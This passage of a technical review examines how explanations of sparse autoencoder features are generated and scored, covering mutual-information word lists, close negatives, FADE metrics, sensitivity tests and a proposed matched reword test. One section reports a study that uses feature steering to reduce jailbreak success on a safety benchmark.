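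The repetition may also come from the text collection, which includes chatbot conversations and sets of instructions where many requests follow the same template ("Write a report on the impact of…"). Removing near-duplicate passages, or sampling across the range of activations as EleutherAI does, would reduce this kind of repetition while still using passages.

### Scoring words instead of passages

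The method takes a fixed vocabulary from the training texts and looks for the M words that carry the most information about a feature. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If H(C) is the uncertainty about which concept is present, and H(C | V′) is what remains of it once the words V′ are known, the mutual information is H(C) − H(C | V′). Wu and colleagues reason that H(C) does not depend on the words, so it is enough to make H(C | V′) as small as possible. For a single feature c, this comes down to picking the words with the highest value of

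p(w | c) · log p(c | w)

The factor p(w | c) measures how strongly the feature suggests the word, and p(c | w) measures how specific the word is to this feature. Both come from the dot product of the feature's vector with the word's output embedding, the vector that the language model uses to compute the word's probability from its final state. Exponentiating the dot product and dividing by the total over all words gives p(w | c), while dividing by the total over all features gives p(c | w). The method doesn't run any text through the model, so it can produce a list of words even for a feature that never fires on the available data.

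A simpler method, raw projection, ranks words by the dot product alone, which gives the same order as p(w | c). But some words have a large dot product with many features, so they rank high for all of them. The factor p(c | w) lowers the rank of such words. Search engines have long used a similar correction, called TF-IDF, with documents in place of features. It multiplies a word's frequency in a document by a measure of how few documents contain the word. "The" is frequent in any one document but occurs in nearly all of them, so it gets almost no weight.

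Suppose there are only two features, equally common, and one is the invented "refund" feature. The table gives made-up probabilities for four words. The last two columns show the score as Wu and colleagues print it in their February 2025 preprint, and a corrected score that divides p(c | w) by the feature's prior probability of 0.5 before taking the logarithm.

| Word | p(w \| c) | p(c \| w) | Score as printed | Score with the prior |
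|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.277 | 0 |
| "refund" | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.032 | 0.176 |
| "reimbursed" | 0.15 | 0.9 | −0.016 | 0.088 |
| "crossword" | 0.001 | 0.5 | −0.0007 | 0 |

Raw projection ranks "the" first. The corrected score ranks "refund" first and "reimbursed" second, and gives zero to the two words that carry no information about which feature is present. The printed score ranks "crossword" first. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the printed score can't exceed zero, and a word can come close to that maximum simply by having almost no connection with the feature.

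The error comes from dropping H(C). Mutual information is the sum over words w and features c of p(w, c) · log [ p(c | w) / p(c) ]. Over the whole vocabulary, the part containing p(c) sums to H(C), which is the same for every choice of words. Over only ten selected words, that part depends on which ten they are, so it has to be kept by dividing p(c | w) by p(c) inside the logarithm.

The slip probably did not affect the experiments, since the code presumably used a working form of the score. One of the published lists contains "detect", "detective", "detected" and "detection", and a ranking that favoured unrelated words would be unlikely to put these four together.

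The corrected score would still not reward variety. It rates each word separately and does not penalise a word for resembling one already on the list, which is why another published example includes both "injury" and "injuries", and both "concern" and "concerns". The variety comes from the vocabulary, which contains each word form only once, and from the tendency of related words to have similar vectors. A list of ten words will therefore be varied whatever the feature responds to. If the "refund" feature responds only to that word, "reimbursed" and "repaid" can still appear on the list because their vectors are close to that of "refund", and a model that summarises the list will write "getting money back".

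So diverse wording in such an explanation is not evidence that the feature follows a meaning, unless the feature actually fired on the different words, as it did on the passages about poisoned food. The method also cannot describe patterns that single words don't capture, such as word order or a fixed phrase. One feature in the paper fires on "This page was last edited on", a notice at the foot of web pages, and no ten separate words would identify it as well as that phrase.

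Girrbach and Akata also describe features by lists of words, but they learn the lists from documents in which the features are active. They model the probability of each word in a document as

p(w) = 0.3 · p₀(w) + 0.7 · Σₖ p(w | k) · θₖ

where p₀(w) is the general frequency of the word and θₖ is the share of feature k in the document's total activation. The first term accounts for common words, so the features don't have to, and an extra weight makes words that occur in few documents count for more. This deals with frequent words in much the same spirit as the mutual-information score. But here "reimbursed" gets onto the list only if it occurs in documents where the feature is active. The price is that the approach needs such documents, and so has nothing to offer for a feature that never fires.

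The dictionary may also be poorly suited to these features, because the language model applies its output embeddings to its final state, while Wu and colleagues compare them with features from layer 8 of 32. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested how often this kind of comparison gives a coherent result. They flagged a feature when the ten words that its vector promotes most form a tight cluster. In Llama 3.1 8B, which like Mistral-7B has 32 layers and separate embeddings for input and output, the share of flagged features was near zero in the earliest layers and rose to over 50% in the last. When they used the input embeddings instead, the share was very high at the start and negligible after the first third of the model.

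The output embeddings may therefore carry little information about many layer 8 features. However, Liu and Deng's test favors lexical features, because one of its three criteria is that the ten words be spelled alike, as "http" and "https" are. A feature for a topic with a varied vocabulary could fail on that criterion alone.

### How many features the method explains

Wu and colleagues tried the method on an SAE with 65,536 features, up to 20 of them active at a time, trained on Mistral-7B-Instruct. They compared it with two methods that use passages. TopAct takes the five text spans that activate the feature most strongly. N2G (Neuron-to-Graph) trims such spans to the tokens that matter most for the activation and masks the others.

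The language model GPT-4o-mini summarized each list of words or spans. In a separate conversation, it then judged whether the summary matched the list, answering "Yes", "Probably", "Maybe" or "No". An explanation counted as successful if the answer was "Yes" or "Probably".

| Method | Material for the summary | Success, features active in the validation texts | Success, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
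| TopAct | 5 spans | 59.16% | 23.17% |
| N2G | 5 trimmed spans | 38.79% | 15.13% |
| Mutual information | 10 words | 67.39% | 66.98% |

The gap is widest in the last column because most features were not active enough in the validation texts for TopAct or N2G to find any spans. Dividing 23.17 by 59.16 suggests that only about 39% were active enough. Wu and colleagues see the larger coverage as an advantage of not relying on activations, and it may be one for features that rarely fire.

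The same figures could also mean that the judge is measuring how easily a language model can find a theme in ten words, which would tell us little about the feature. If 39% of the features were active and the method succeeded on 67.39% of them, an overall rate of 66.98% means that it succeeded on about 66.7% of the inactive ones. The success rate therefore hardly depends on whether a feature ever responded to anything in the validation texts. Running random directions through the same procedure, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with BERT, would show how much of the 67% is due to the features, but the comparison covers only TopAct and N2G.

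In the mutual-information method, a model judges each summary by comparing it with the words that another call to the same model used to write it. A summary can therefore pass even if it is wrong about when the feature fires. OpenAI's procedure can catch such errors because it checks explanations against the feature's true activations.

Wu and colleagues also used different prompts for words and spans, because the prompt for words worked poorly on spans. In the prompt for words, the first worked example summarises a list as being about social justice. The list includes "racial", "discrimination" and "equality", but also "utterly", "holding" and "tone", so the example steers the summariser towards finding a theme and ignoring words that don't fit. In the prompt for spans, one example answer is just the phrase "cross-function". These examples may explain part of the contrast between topical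 and lexical summaries.

Some of the published lists are loose enough to raise the same worry. The summary "Culinary arts and craftsmanship" is based on "construction", "variety", "manual", "design", "fit", "dinner", "brand", "craft", "lunch" and "um". Another list, which includes "jazz", "critics", "kids", "mind" and "stake", was summarized as "Impact of jazz music on youth and critical awareness". The paper's appendix presents both as evidence that the method is robust. In its 21 lists, "stake" and "composition" each appear three times, for features that supposedly concern subjects as different as music lessons and energy supply. The factor p(c | w) should have removed words like these, which are associated with many features. Other lists are coherent, such as one with "crime", "criminal", "detective" and "security".

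Wu and colleagues attribute N2G's low score to a stronger bias towards lexical patterns. They give the example of a feature whose spans include "Prior to Chomsky's work" and "Before the GPS", which they read as references to related work. N2G masks part of each span and keeps mainly "Before" and "Prior to", which they think changes the meaning. But N2G masks the words that matter least to the activation. If the feature still responds strongly without "the" in front of "GPS" or the whole of Chomsky's name, those words were not essential to it, and "expressions for 'earlier than'" might be a better explanation than "referring to related work". The trimmed spans carry information about the feature that a more appealing summary can lose.

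*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of plausible summaries that proved wrong when checked against the feature itself. Neuronpedia labeled one feature as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it at all. The feature responded to material on the programming language Dart. A baseline explainer labeled another feature as third-person singular verbs, when the trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. Neither label came from the mutual-information method, but both are coherent and sound reasonable, so a judge that compares a summary with its own source material would have little reason to reject them.

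Researchers disagree about how explanations typically err. Wu and colleagues find existing explanations too tied to wording, while *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* finds them too broad. Both can be right about different features, so a method that always pushes explanations towards topics will improve those that are too tied to wording and worsen those that are too broad.

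### Steering as evidence

The best reply to these objections is that the explanations were useful. Wu and colleagues used them to defend Mistral-7B-Instruct against jailbreaks, prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. GPT-4o-mini used the explanations to identify 141 features related to safety and 48 related to harmful content. The researchers then kept the safety features active at a fixed strength while Mistral generated its answer, switched off the harmful ones whenever they fired, or did both. They measured the share of attacks that succeeded on Salad-Bench, a safety benchmark, and the quality of ordinary answers on MT-Bench, which has a ten-point scale. To save time, they ran the tests on a random tenth of the samples.

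| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 6.5 |
| Switch off harmful features | 81.0% | 5.9 |
| Strengthen safety features | 73.2% | 6.0 |
| Both | 72.8% | 5.9 |
| Self-Reminder (a prompt) | 73.0% | 6.3 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from strengthening the safety features. The intervention is a modest defence, since Self-Reminder, which only adds a reminder to respond responsibly, did about as well and reduced helpfulness less. The comparison between explanation methods is more relevant here. When GPT-4o-mini chose the safety features from the mutual-information lists, attack success was 73.2%, compared with 83.0% using TopAct explanations and 80.6% using N2G explanations. Adjusting the strength of the intervention did not clearly improve the TopAct or N2G results. All three methods described the same SAE, so the mutual-information lists led to a more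 useful selection of features.

That advantage could simply come from having more features to choose from, rather than from better descriptions. TopAct explained at most about 15,000 of the 65,536 features, while the mutual-information method explained about 44,000. A fairer test would give each method the same features to choose from and strengthen the same number of them.

Wu and colleagues' examples of the difference are also ambiguous. One feature selected using N2G's explanations had the spans "locks", "lock" and "have a two-stage lock", summarised as locking mechanisms or security systems. One selected using their own method had words such as "phone", "location", "precise" and "smoke", summarised as emergency response and location tracking. They conclude that broader explanations are needed, but the N2G explanation may well be accurate. The mistake in this case was to classify the feature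 as safety-related, since a feature about locks is a poor tool for getting a model to refuse a harmful request. An accurate explanation should make that easy to see.

There is also reason to expect the method to find good features for steering even if its lists describe their triggers badly. It chooses words by their output embeddings, so it favours the words that a feature's vector would directly promote if nothing in the later layers interfered. Strengthening a feature whose list is full of safety vocabulary therefore adds a vector that already tends to promote that vocabulary. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the related hypothesis that only features with a strong influence on the output are effective for steering. On this view, the steering test supports the lists as descriptions of what a feature does to the output, but leaves open what activates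 it.

Success at steering is also generally only weak evidence of interpretability. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* compared the two across 90 SAEs on three language models and found a relatively weak positive association. The study compared whole SAEs, so the link could be closer for individual features, but the result gives no reason to assume that it is.

The steering result also depends on the layer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the defence at layers 16 and 24, attacks succeeded 83.6% and 82.6% of the time, slightly more often than with no defence. They suggest that a late intervention leaves the model too few layers to adjust its answer. If so, the result depends on when the intervention happens as well as on how good the explanations are. Liu and Deng's results for Llama suggest that word lists drawn from output embeddings should become more reliable in later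 layers, but steering with them stopped working there.

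## Harder tests: close negatives and newly written text

Random negatives rarely expose an explanation that is too abstract. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, NeurIPS 2025) instead uses a similarity search to find close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the activating examples but do not activate the feature. An explanation that covers a close negative is wrong about that sentence, so a few close negatives can falsify an explanation that hundreds of random texts fail to falsify. The researchers used this stricter test to uncover biases in existing methods.

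Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi also split each explanation into separate components, which suits a polysemantic feature better than a single phrase does. For the "cookie" feature in Gemma 2 9B, one component could cover baked cookies and another browser cookies, with no need for a category that includes both. The explainer then refines its explanations over several rounds, organised as a tree, so it can keep more than one revision open when a counterexample allows several repairs. For instance, if "reimbursed" turns out not to activate the invented feature, an explainer could narrow "getting money back" either to the word "refund" or to returned goods. They report that both the format and the tree improved the explanations.

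### The "refund" feature under a harder test

Suppose the feature activates only on the word "refund". With ten "refund" texts as positives and ten random texts as negatives, the explanation "getting money back" still gets a detection score of 1.0. If we replace the random texts with ten paraphrases such as "The shop reimbursed me in full", the feature does not activate on any of them, but the explanation matches them all. The score falls to ½ · (1 + 0) = 0.5, which is chance level.

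More generally, if a share q of the negatives are paraphrases of this kind, the score is 1 − q/2. In random text q might be one in a thousand, which gives 0.9995. The error therefore barely lowers the score unless testers deliberately include such paraphrases among the negatives.

If the feature responds to the idea, the same paraphrases activate it, so they count as positives. The explanation "the word 'refund'" then matches all the top examples but only half of a set that also includes the paraphrases. The test also includes texts that use the word without the idea, like the crossword sentence, which are positives for the word feature and negatives for the idea feature. The table gives the detection score in each case, with ten texts of each kind.

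| The feature follows | Explanation | Top examples and random negatives | With paraphrases | With paraphrases and crossword texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word | "the word 'refund'" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| the word | "getting money back" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| the idea | "the word 'refund'" | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| the idea | "getting money back" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A researcher has to run the model on a paraphrase to find out whether it is a positive or a negative, and the result is the most informative part of the test.

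The kind of similarity used to find close negatives also affects which errors they expose. A search for sentences with a similar meaning will find reimbursements, which expose an explanation that is too abstract, while a search for shared words will find crosswords, which expose one that is too literal for those texts. Neither kind of negative can reveal that an explanation has left out the paraphrases on which the feature fires, so the positives have to be diverse to catch that error.

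A low score on close negatives can also mislead. In the second row of the table, "getting money back" has the right subject and would be useful to someone who only wants a rough idea of what the feature concerns. The 0.5 depends on how the tester mixed the negatives, so it can't be compared with an ordinary detection score. And if the feature responds to the idea unreliably, a search for close negatives will collect the refund texts it missed. The correct explanation then loses points for covering those texts, although the fault is in the feature.

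### Text written from the explanation

Close negatives can only be found if the text collection contains them, but writing new text avoids this limit. In 2023, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write sentences to match OpenAI's neuron explanations. The precision and recall they measured combine into an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons scored 0, so OpenAI's explanations, though flawed, carried some information about their neurons.

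They checked the generated sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid. Most of the mistakes concerned form, such as spelling, because GPT-3.5 receives text as tokens rather than letters. For explanations about form, they used a pattern-matching program instead. Lexical explanations are easier to test this way because a program can check whether a text contains "refund" but not whether it is about getting money back.

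To count false positives, testers must first decide what an explanation covers, and Huang and colleagues found that ordinary language often leaves this unclear. One explanation was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". "Pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza. A lenient tester and a strict one would give the same explanation different scores.

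The 2023 audit also tested whether the explanations identified neurons that the model uses. The researchers gave GPT-2 XL prompts that it completes correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is". They then replaced the activations of selected neurons with the values from a run on "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons encode the year, the model should answer 2001.

They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, expressions of time and locations, which together account for 27% of the explanations. Neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations had about the same effect as neurons chosen at random, except for those explained as numerical, which did better. Neurons chosen because they fired on the right words in the test sentences had a much larger effect, and in the first layer the best 20% of them accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. So the model used some of its neurons for these concepts,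 but the explanations were a poor guide to which ones. However, no single neuron changed the model's behaviour on its own, so a weak result for one explanation is little evidence of whether that explanation is correct.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines tests of activation and effect for SAE features. It scores each description on four measures and uses the pattern of high and low scores to identify what went wrong.

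| Measure | What the researchers do | A low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Have a model write texts from the description and compare their activations with those of ordinary text | The description is too imprecise to produce activating text, or is wrong |
| Responsiveness | Have a model rate natural texts for the described concept and compare activations with and without it | Texts with the concept activate the feature no more than others do |
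| Purity | Rank the same rated texts by activation and see whether the top ones contain the concept | The feature also fires strongly on other things |
| Faithfulness | Change the feature's activation while the model writes and look for the concept in the output | The feature does not make the model produce the concept |

Clarity and responsiveness both use an absolute Gini coefficient. If a_c is the activation of a randomly chosen text with the concept and a_n that of one without it, then

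G = | 2 · P(a_c > a_n) − 1 |

A value of 1 means the two groups separate completely, and 0 means they are thoroughly mixed. Since an SAE feature is zero on nearly all ordinary text, clarity is roughly the share of the written texts that activate it, under the usual convention of counting ties as half.

Purity is the average precision. Moving down the ranking, with recall rⱼ and precision pⱼ at each cut-off j,

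AP = Σⱼ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) · pⱼ

Here precision means the share of texts above the cut-off that contain the concept. In the neuron audit, the term meant the reverse, the share of matching texts that activated the neuron.

For faithfulness, the model continues 50 natural texts for 30 tokens each, with the feature's activation set to several multiples between −50 and 50. If R is the list of shares of continuations that contain the concept, and R₀ is the share with the feature switched off,

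faithfulness = max( max(R) − R₀ , 0 ) / (1 − R₀)

If 2% of continuations mention refunds with the feature off and 20% do at the best setting, faithfulness is 0.18 / 0.98, or about 0.18. Because the formula uses the best of several settings, the score will often be slightly above zero by chance alone.

Puri and colleagues give an example similar to the "refund" problem. A feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description is just "belt". Responsiveness and purity are both high, because the natural texts with the strongest activations contain the word "belt" and the sample includes few other uses of the word. Clarity is low, because a model asked to write about belts mostly writes about the kind that holds up trousers. These written texts provide the close negatives that the natural sample lacked.

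Clarity would also expose the flaw in "getting money back" as a description of a feature that responds only to the word "refund". The prompt calls for texts that vary in style and context, and allows the concept to be left implicit. If 8 of 15 written texts used the word, clarity would be about 0.53.

All three activation measures can fail to detect the opposite error. Suppose again that the feature responds to the idea, reaching 10 on "refund" and 4 on "reimbursed", but the description is "the word 'refund'". Every text written from this description contains the word and activates the feature, so clarity is close to 1. Responsiveness and purity depend only on the order of the activations. In the natural sample, every text with "refund" ranks above every text with "reimbursed", so both scores are perfect.

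Purity would fall if "reimbursed" activated the feature as strongly as "refund" did, but the rating scale might hide this. The rater gives each text 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly or vaguely present and 2 if it is clear, and Puri and colleagues discard the 1s to leave two clean groups. When the description is about refunds, a text about a reimbursement could easily get a 1, so the discarded texts may be the ones that show whether a description is at the right level. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which reuses all four measures for descriptions in a structured language, also discards them.

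Puri and colleagues evaluated 1,000 random features in each of several settings. These are the averages for Gemma 2 2B, with the language model GPT-4o-mini as judge:

| Units and descriptions | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, the team's own descriptions | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, own descriptions | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
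| SAE with 65,000 features, own descriptions | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| SAE with 16,000 features, Neuronpedia's descriptions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| SAE with 65,000 features, Neuronpedia's descriptions | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

SAE features are purer than neurons and have more effect on the output, but it is harder to describe them well enough for a model to write text that activates them. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity, like the "belt" feature. They suspect that larger SAEs split concepts so finely that the explainer can't describe the exact concept. Descriptions of the right subject at the wrong level would produce the same pattern.

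The team's own descriptions beat Neuronpedia's on clarity by 0.14 in the smaller SAE, but this may be because they are more literal. The team prompted the explainer to focus "exclusively on the tokens that activate", and one of the prompt's sample answers is "Presence of the word 'all'". A more literal description leaves the model that writes the test texts less room to stray from the trigger, so it will tend to score higher on clarity whether or not it covers everything the feature does.

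FADE shows how misleading a single score can be. Puri and colleagues evaluated published descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which came from an explainer whose training had favoured high simulation scores. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores were only marginally better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity. Puri and colleagues also described SAE features by the ten words that each feature's vector most promotes in the output, much as the mutual-information method does. Of the four approaches compared, these word lists had the highest faithfulness, at 0.29 against 0.21 for the others, and the lowest clarity, at 0.38. That fits the earlier doubts about the mutual-information lists.

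Faithfulness tests can't separate form from meaning either. If strengthening a feature makes the model keep repeating "refund", a rater may well decide that the output is about getting money back, and the procedure does not check whether the text still makes sense. Ma and colleagues tested supposed reasoning features by measuring how steering affected benchmark results, which are harder to fake. In their small study, the changes were minimal.

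### Text written from the examples

When text written from an explanation fails to activate the feature, the explanation may be wrong, or the feature may not fire reliably on the kind of text it represents. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) separates these possibilities by testing the feature without an explanation. It defines sensitivity as the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to its activating examples.

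For each feature, they collect 15 activating examples from 2 million tokens of text: the ten with the highest activations and five sampled with more weight on stronger activations. Each example contains the active token and the ten tokens on each side of it. GPT-4.1-mini reads the examples and writes ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatically generated description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

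The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features and removed those with too few examples and those that stopped firing when the examples were cut short, which left 2,061. Most of these were sensitive. But of the 1,347 features whose explanations scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. So a feature can have a high-scoring explanation and still not fire on most texts that match the explanation.

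Each feature was tested on only ten texts, so some low scores could be due to chance. The average sensitivity in SAEs of this size was about 0.86. If all 1,347 features had exactly that sensitivity and each text were an independent trial, about ten features would score 0.5 or less by chance, and practically none would score 0.2 or less. Most of the 82 low scores are therefore probably not due to chance.

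To check whether the new texts were bad imitations, Tian and colleagues had people compare single texts with a feature's activating examples without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 written texts that had failed to activate a feature, people judged 79% indistinguishable from the examples, nearly the same as the 83% for true activating examples. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated.

The written texts also weren't copies of the activating examples. A written text and an activating example shared a run of at least five tokens, ending at the active token, in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for pairs of activating examples. Overlaps of two or more tokens were slightly more common with the written texts (20.8% compared with 18.0%). But this check doesn't make sensitivity a reword test, because a text can share no two-token run with the examples and still contain the same crucial word.

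The invented feature's score would depend on whether GPT-4.1-mini repeated the word "refund" in its new sentences. If all ten contained it, the feature would score 1.0 whether it tracked the word or the meaning. If the wording varied and the feature tracked only the word, its sensitivity would drop, even though it fires on every "refund". The human judges would not notice, because a sentence about a reimbursement does look like the examples. Some of the 82 features may score low for this reason, with a precise lexical trigger that neither the model nor the judges spotted.

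Other features may suffer from feature absorption. When an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, the sparsity penalty is lower if only the algebra feature is active on algebra text. The mathematics feature then has an exception that no natural concept would have. The explanation "mathematics" is, strictly speaking, too broad, but a person would hardly recognise "mathematics except where the algebra feature is active" as an idea.

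Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity declines as SAEs grow. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. The team also tested seven SAE designs on smaller collections, and wider SAEs were less sensitive in all seven. SAEs that keep more features active at once were slightly more sensitive.

These values are much higher than the clarity scores in FADE, where descriptions for a 65,000-feature SAE on the same model produced activating text only about half the time. A model that sees the examples themselves appears to do far better, which suggests that most of the failures come from the descriptions. But the two studies used different layers, and Tian and colleagues excluded 51% of the features in SAEs of that width before measuring. Separating the two faults would require running both tests on the same features.

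### Which metrics notice a wrong explanation

Problems can come from the formula that turns the results into a score as well as from the test texts. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 metrics by deliberately damaging correct explanations. They treat an explanation as a list of labels marking which inputs contain the concept. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the positive labels, which makes the explanation too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random positive labels to double their number, which makes it too broad. A metric passes if its score falls for more than 90% of units in each test.

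The motivating example is a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall, the share of activating pictures that the explanation covers, is 1 for both "pet" and "animal". Precision, the share of covered pictures that activate the neuron, is 1 for "pet", "dog" and "cat", so neither metric alone can identify "pet" as the right answer. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that are both activating and covered, divided by the number that are either. It is 1 only for "pet".

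The next table shows how the problem grows when the concept is rare. The scores are calculated for an ideal unit that is active on one text in a thousand, with an explanation that covers either half of those texts or all of them plus an equal number of other texts. The percentages are the shares of real units, in image and language models, for which Oikarinen and colleagues found that the score fell by more than 0.001.

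| Metric | Score if too narrow | Units where it fell | Score if too broad | Units where it fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 98.7% | 1.00 | 0.0% |
| Precision | 1.00 | 45.7% | 0.50 | 99.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 98.7% | 0.9995 | 53.7% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 93.7% | 0.67 | 99.8% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 93.6% | 0.50 | 99.8% |
| Correlation, representative sample | 0.71 | 99.4% | 0.71 | 99.9% |
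| Correlation, half top examples and half random | 0.58 | 87.8% | about 1.00 | 60.3% |

EleutherAI's detection and fuzzing scores use balanced accuracy, which barely changes when an explanation wrongly covers an extra thousandth of all texts, because the scorer still rejects nearly the same share of negatives. The AUROC of the embedding score has the same weakness and fell for only 59.2% of units in the extra-labels test. OpenAI's simulation score is a correlation on half top and half random excerpts. That version also failed, though the plain correlation passed both tests. The most widely used scores for language models are therefore all poor at identifying explanations that are too broad. Researchers who pick their prompts and explainers by these scores could easily drift towards the broad explanations that Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi complain about.

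Oikarinen and colleagues found the opposite bias in tests on generated text, which can miss that an explanation is too narrow. If a generator receives the explanation "dog" for the pet neuron, it writes only about dogs, and the neuron fires every time. The test never includes cats, so it doesn't reveal that the explanation omits them. Clarity and the evaluation in *SAEExplainer* are both tests of this type. *SAEExplainer* gives an explanation of the Dart feature that names objects such as "package:flutter" and "Zone", and texts written from it activated the feature strongly. This is good evidence that the explanation isn't too broad, but the explanation might still cover only part of what the feature responds to.

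The team also tested how reliably each metric ranked correct explanations above wrong ones, using units whose function they knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation on a representative sample scored highest at 0.88, and F1 scored 0.81. Correlation on top and random examples scored only 0.66.

Switching to F1 or plain correlation is not enough. If a feature is active on one text in a thousand, and an explanation wrongly covers one more in a thousand, a random sample needs about 20,000 texts to include 20 of the errors. The usual sample of a hundred negatives will nearly always contain none, so even a metric that passes the test in theory won't detect the problem. Close negatives provide the same information with far fewer texts. But they don't reflect how often such texts occur, so the score no longer measures how often the explanation will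 be wrong on ordinary text.

Random labels also imitate real mistakes only crudely. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the too-broad test with real broader categories and got essentially the same results, which is reassuring for errors like calling a dog neuron an animal neuron. But "the word 'refund'" is neither broader nor narrower than "getting money back". The two descriptions overlap, but the first also covers a crossword that contains the word, and the second also covers a reimbursement described without it. An explanation at the wrong level is usually too broad and too narrow at once, so a test has to check for both errors.

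### What a matched reword test would need

The tests differ in which of the two confusions they can detect. The table uses the invented feature and assumes that, if the feature follows the idea, it responds more weakly to "reimbursed" than to "refund."

| Test | Follows the word, explained as the idea | Follows the idea, explained as the word |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples and random negatives | misses it | misses it |
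| All activation strengths and random negatives | misses it | catches it |
| Negatives with a similar meaning | catches it | misses it |
| Texts written from the explanation (clarity) | catches it if the writer varies the words | misses it |
| Purity | misses it unless the sample includes close negatives | misses it |

Combining the second and third tests would cover both confusions if the text collection contains enough paraphrases. A more direct approach is to write four matched groups of sentences for each feature: with both the word and the idea, with only the idea, with only the word, and with neither. The sentences should otherwise be as alike as possible. For the last group, "The shop gave me a receipt" is better than a sentence about volcanoes because it keeps the shop and the grammar.

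If the average activations in the four groups are 10, 4, 0 and 0, the feature activates only when the idea is present, and the word just strengthens the response. Averages of 10, 0, 9 and 0 would mean the feature follows the word almost regardless of meaning. Averages of 10, 0, 0 and 0 would mean it activates only when both are present, so neither of the two short explanations would be right.

Ma and colleagues came closest to a matched test in their work on reasoning features. They inserted tokens into ordinary text, which tests whether a feature reacts to the words alone, and they paraphrased text, which tests whether it reacts to the same idea in different words. But they paraphrased only for features that had not reacted to the inserted tokens, and they searched for paraphrases that stopped the feature from activating. Such a search can show that failures exist, but estimating how common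 they are requires paraphrases chosen without regard to their result.

The rewording test also needs a baseline. A feature with a sensitivity of 0.8 will miss a fifth of new texts even when they contain the word it usually fires on, and rewording doesn't cause those misses. The effect of rewording is the difference between the feature's firing rates on new sentences with and without that word. With ten sentences in each group and firing rates around 0.8, this difference has a standard error of about 0.18, which is too large to say much about any one feature. With fifty sentences in each group, the standard error falls to 0.08.

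People would have to check a sample of the sentences, as Karne and Tian and colleagues did, to confirm that the paraphrases keep the meaning. The measurement should cover every token of a sentence, not just the last. The model that writes the sentences should not also write the explanation, because it may overlook the same trigger in both tasks. Some of this can already be automated. The agent described in *automating interpretability with agents 2* can test its own hypotheses about a feature and revise its explanation.

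Choosing the word to remove may be the hardest part. The choice is obvious for "refund", but some features follow a phrase like "Let's break down" or a grammatical pattern. Such a feature will still fire on a paraphrase that changes the nouns and keeps the construction, so a careless tester would conclude that it follows a meaning. The paraphrases therefore have to vary the sentence structure as well as the vocabulary. A few in another language would remove nearly all of the original form.

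## One feature, several patterns: PRISM, NeuronScope and CircuitLens

A reword test checks one guess about what a feature responds to, but some features have several unrelated triggers, so no single guess is right. An explainer that has to describe such a feature in one sentence may mention only the most common trigger, or it may choose a category broad enough to include them all. Detection scores penalise the first mistake only lightly, since an explanation that covers 80% of the activating texts can still score 0.90. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, give "variety of words on variety of topics" as an example of an overly broad description. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, say that writing one description per feature creates an "illusion of monosemanticity", because every feature then seems to have a single meaning.

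Three recent methods look for several patterns per feature. Their main difficulty is deciding what counts as a separate pattern. The invented "refund" feature might respond to one meaning, getting money back, in many wordings, or only to the word itself, which appears in many topics, from airlines to tax. A method that groups activating texts by topic may find several patterns in either case.

### PRISM: one explanation per group of texts

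Kopf and colleagues designed PRISM for both neurons and SAE features. They run 512-token excerpts of web text through the model, rank them by the feature's mean activation, and keep 1,000 excerpts spread evenly over the top 1%. This range is narrower than EleutherAI's deciles but much wider than a list of the ten strongest excerpts. An embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, with similar texts close together, and k-means clustering divides the vectors into five groups. Finally, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each group, with the most active tokens in square brackets, and writes one description per group.

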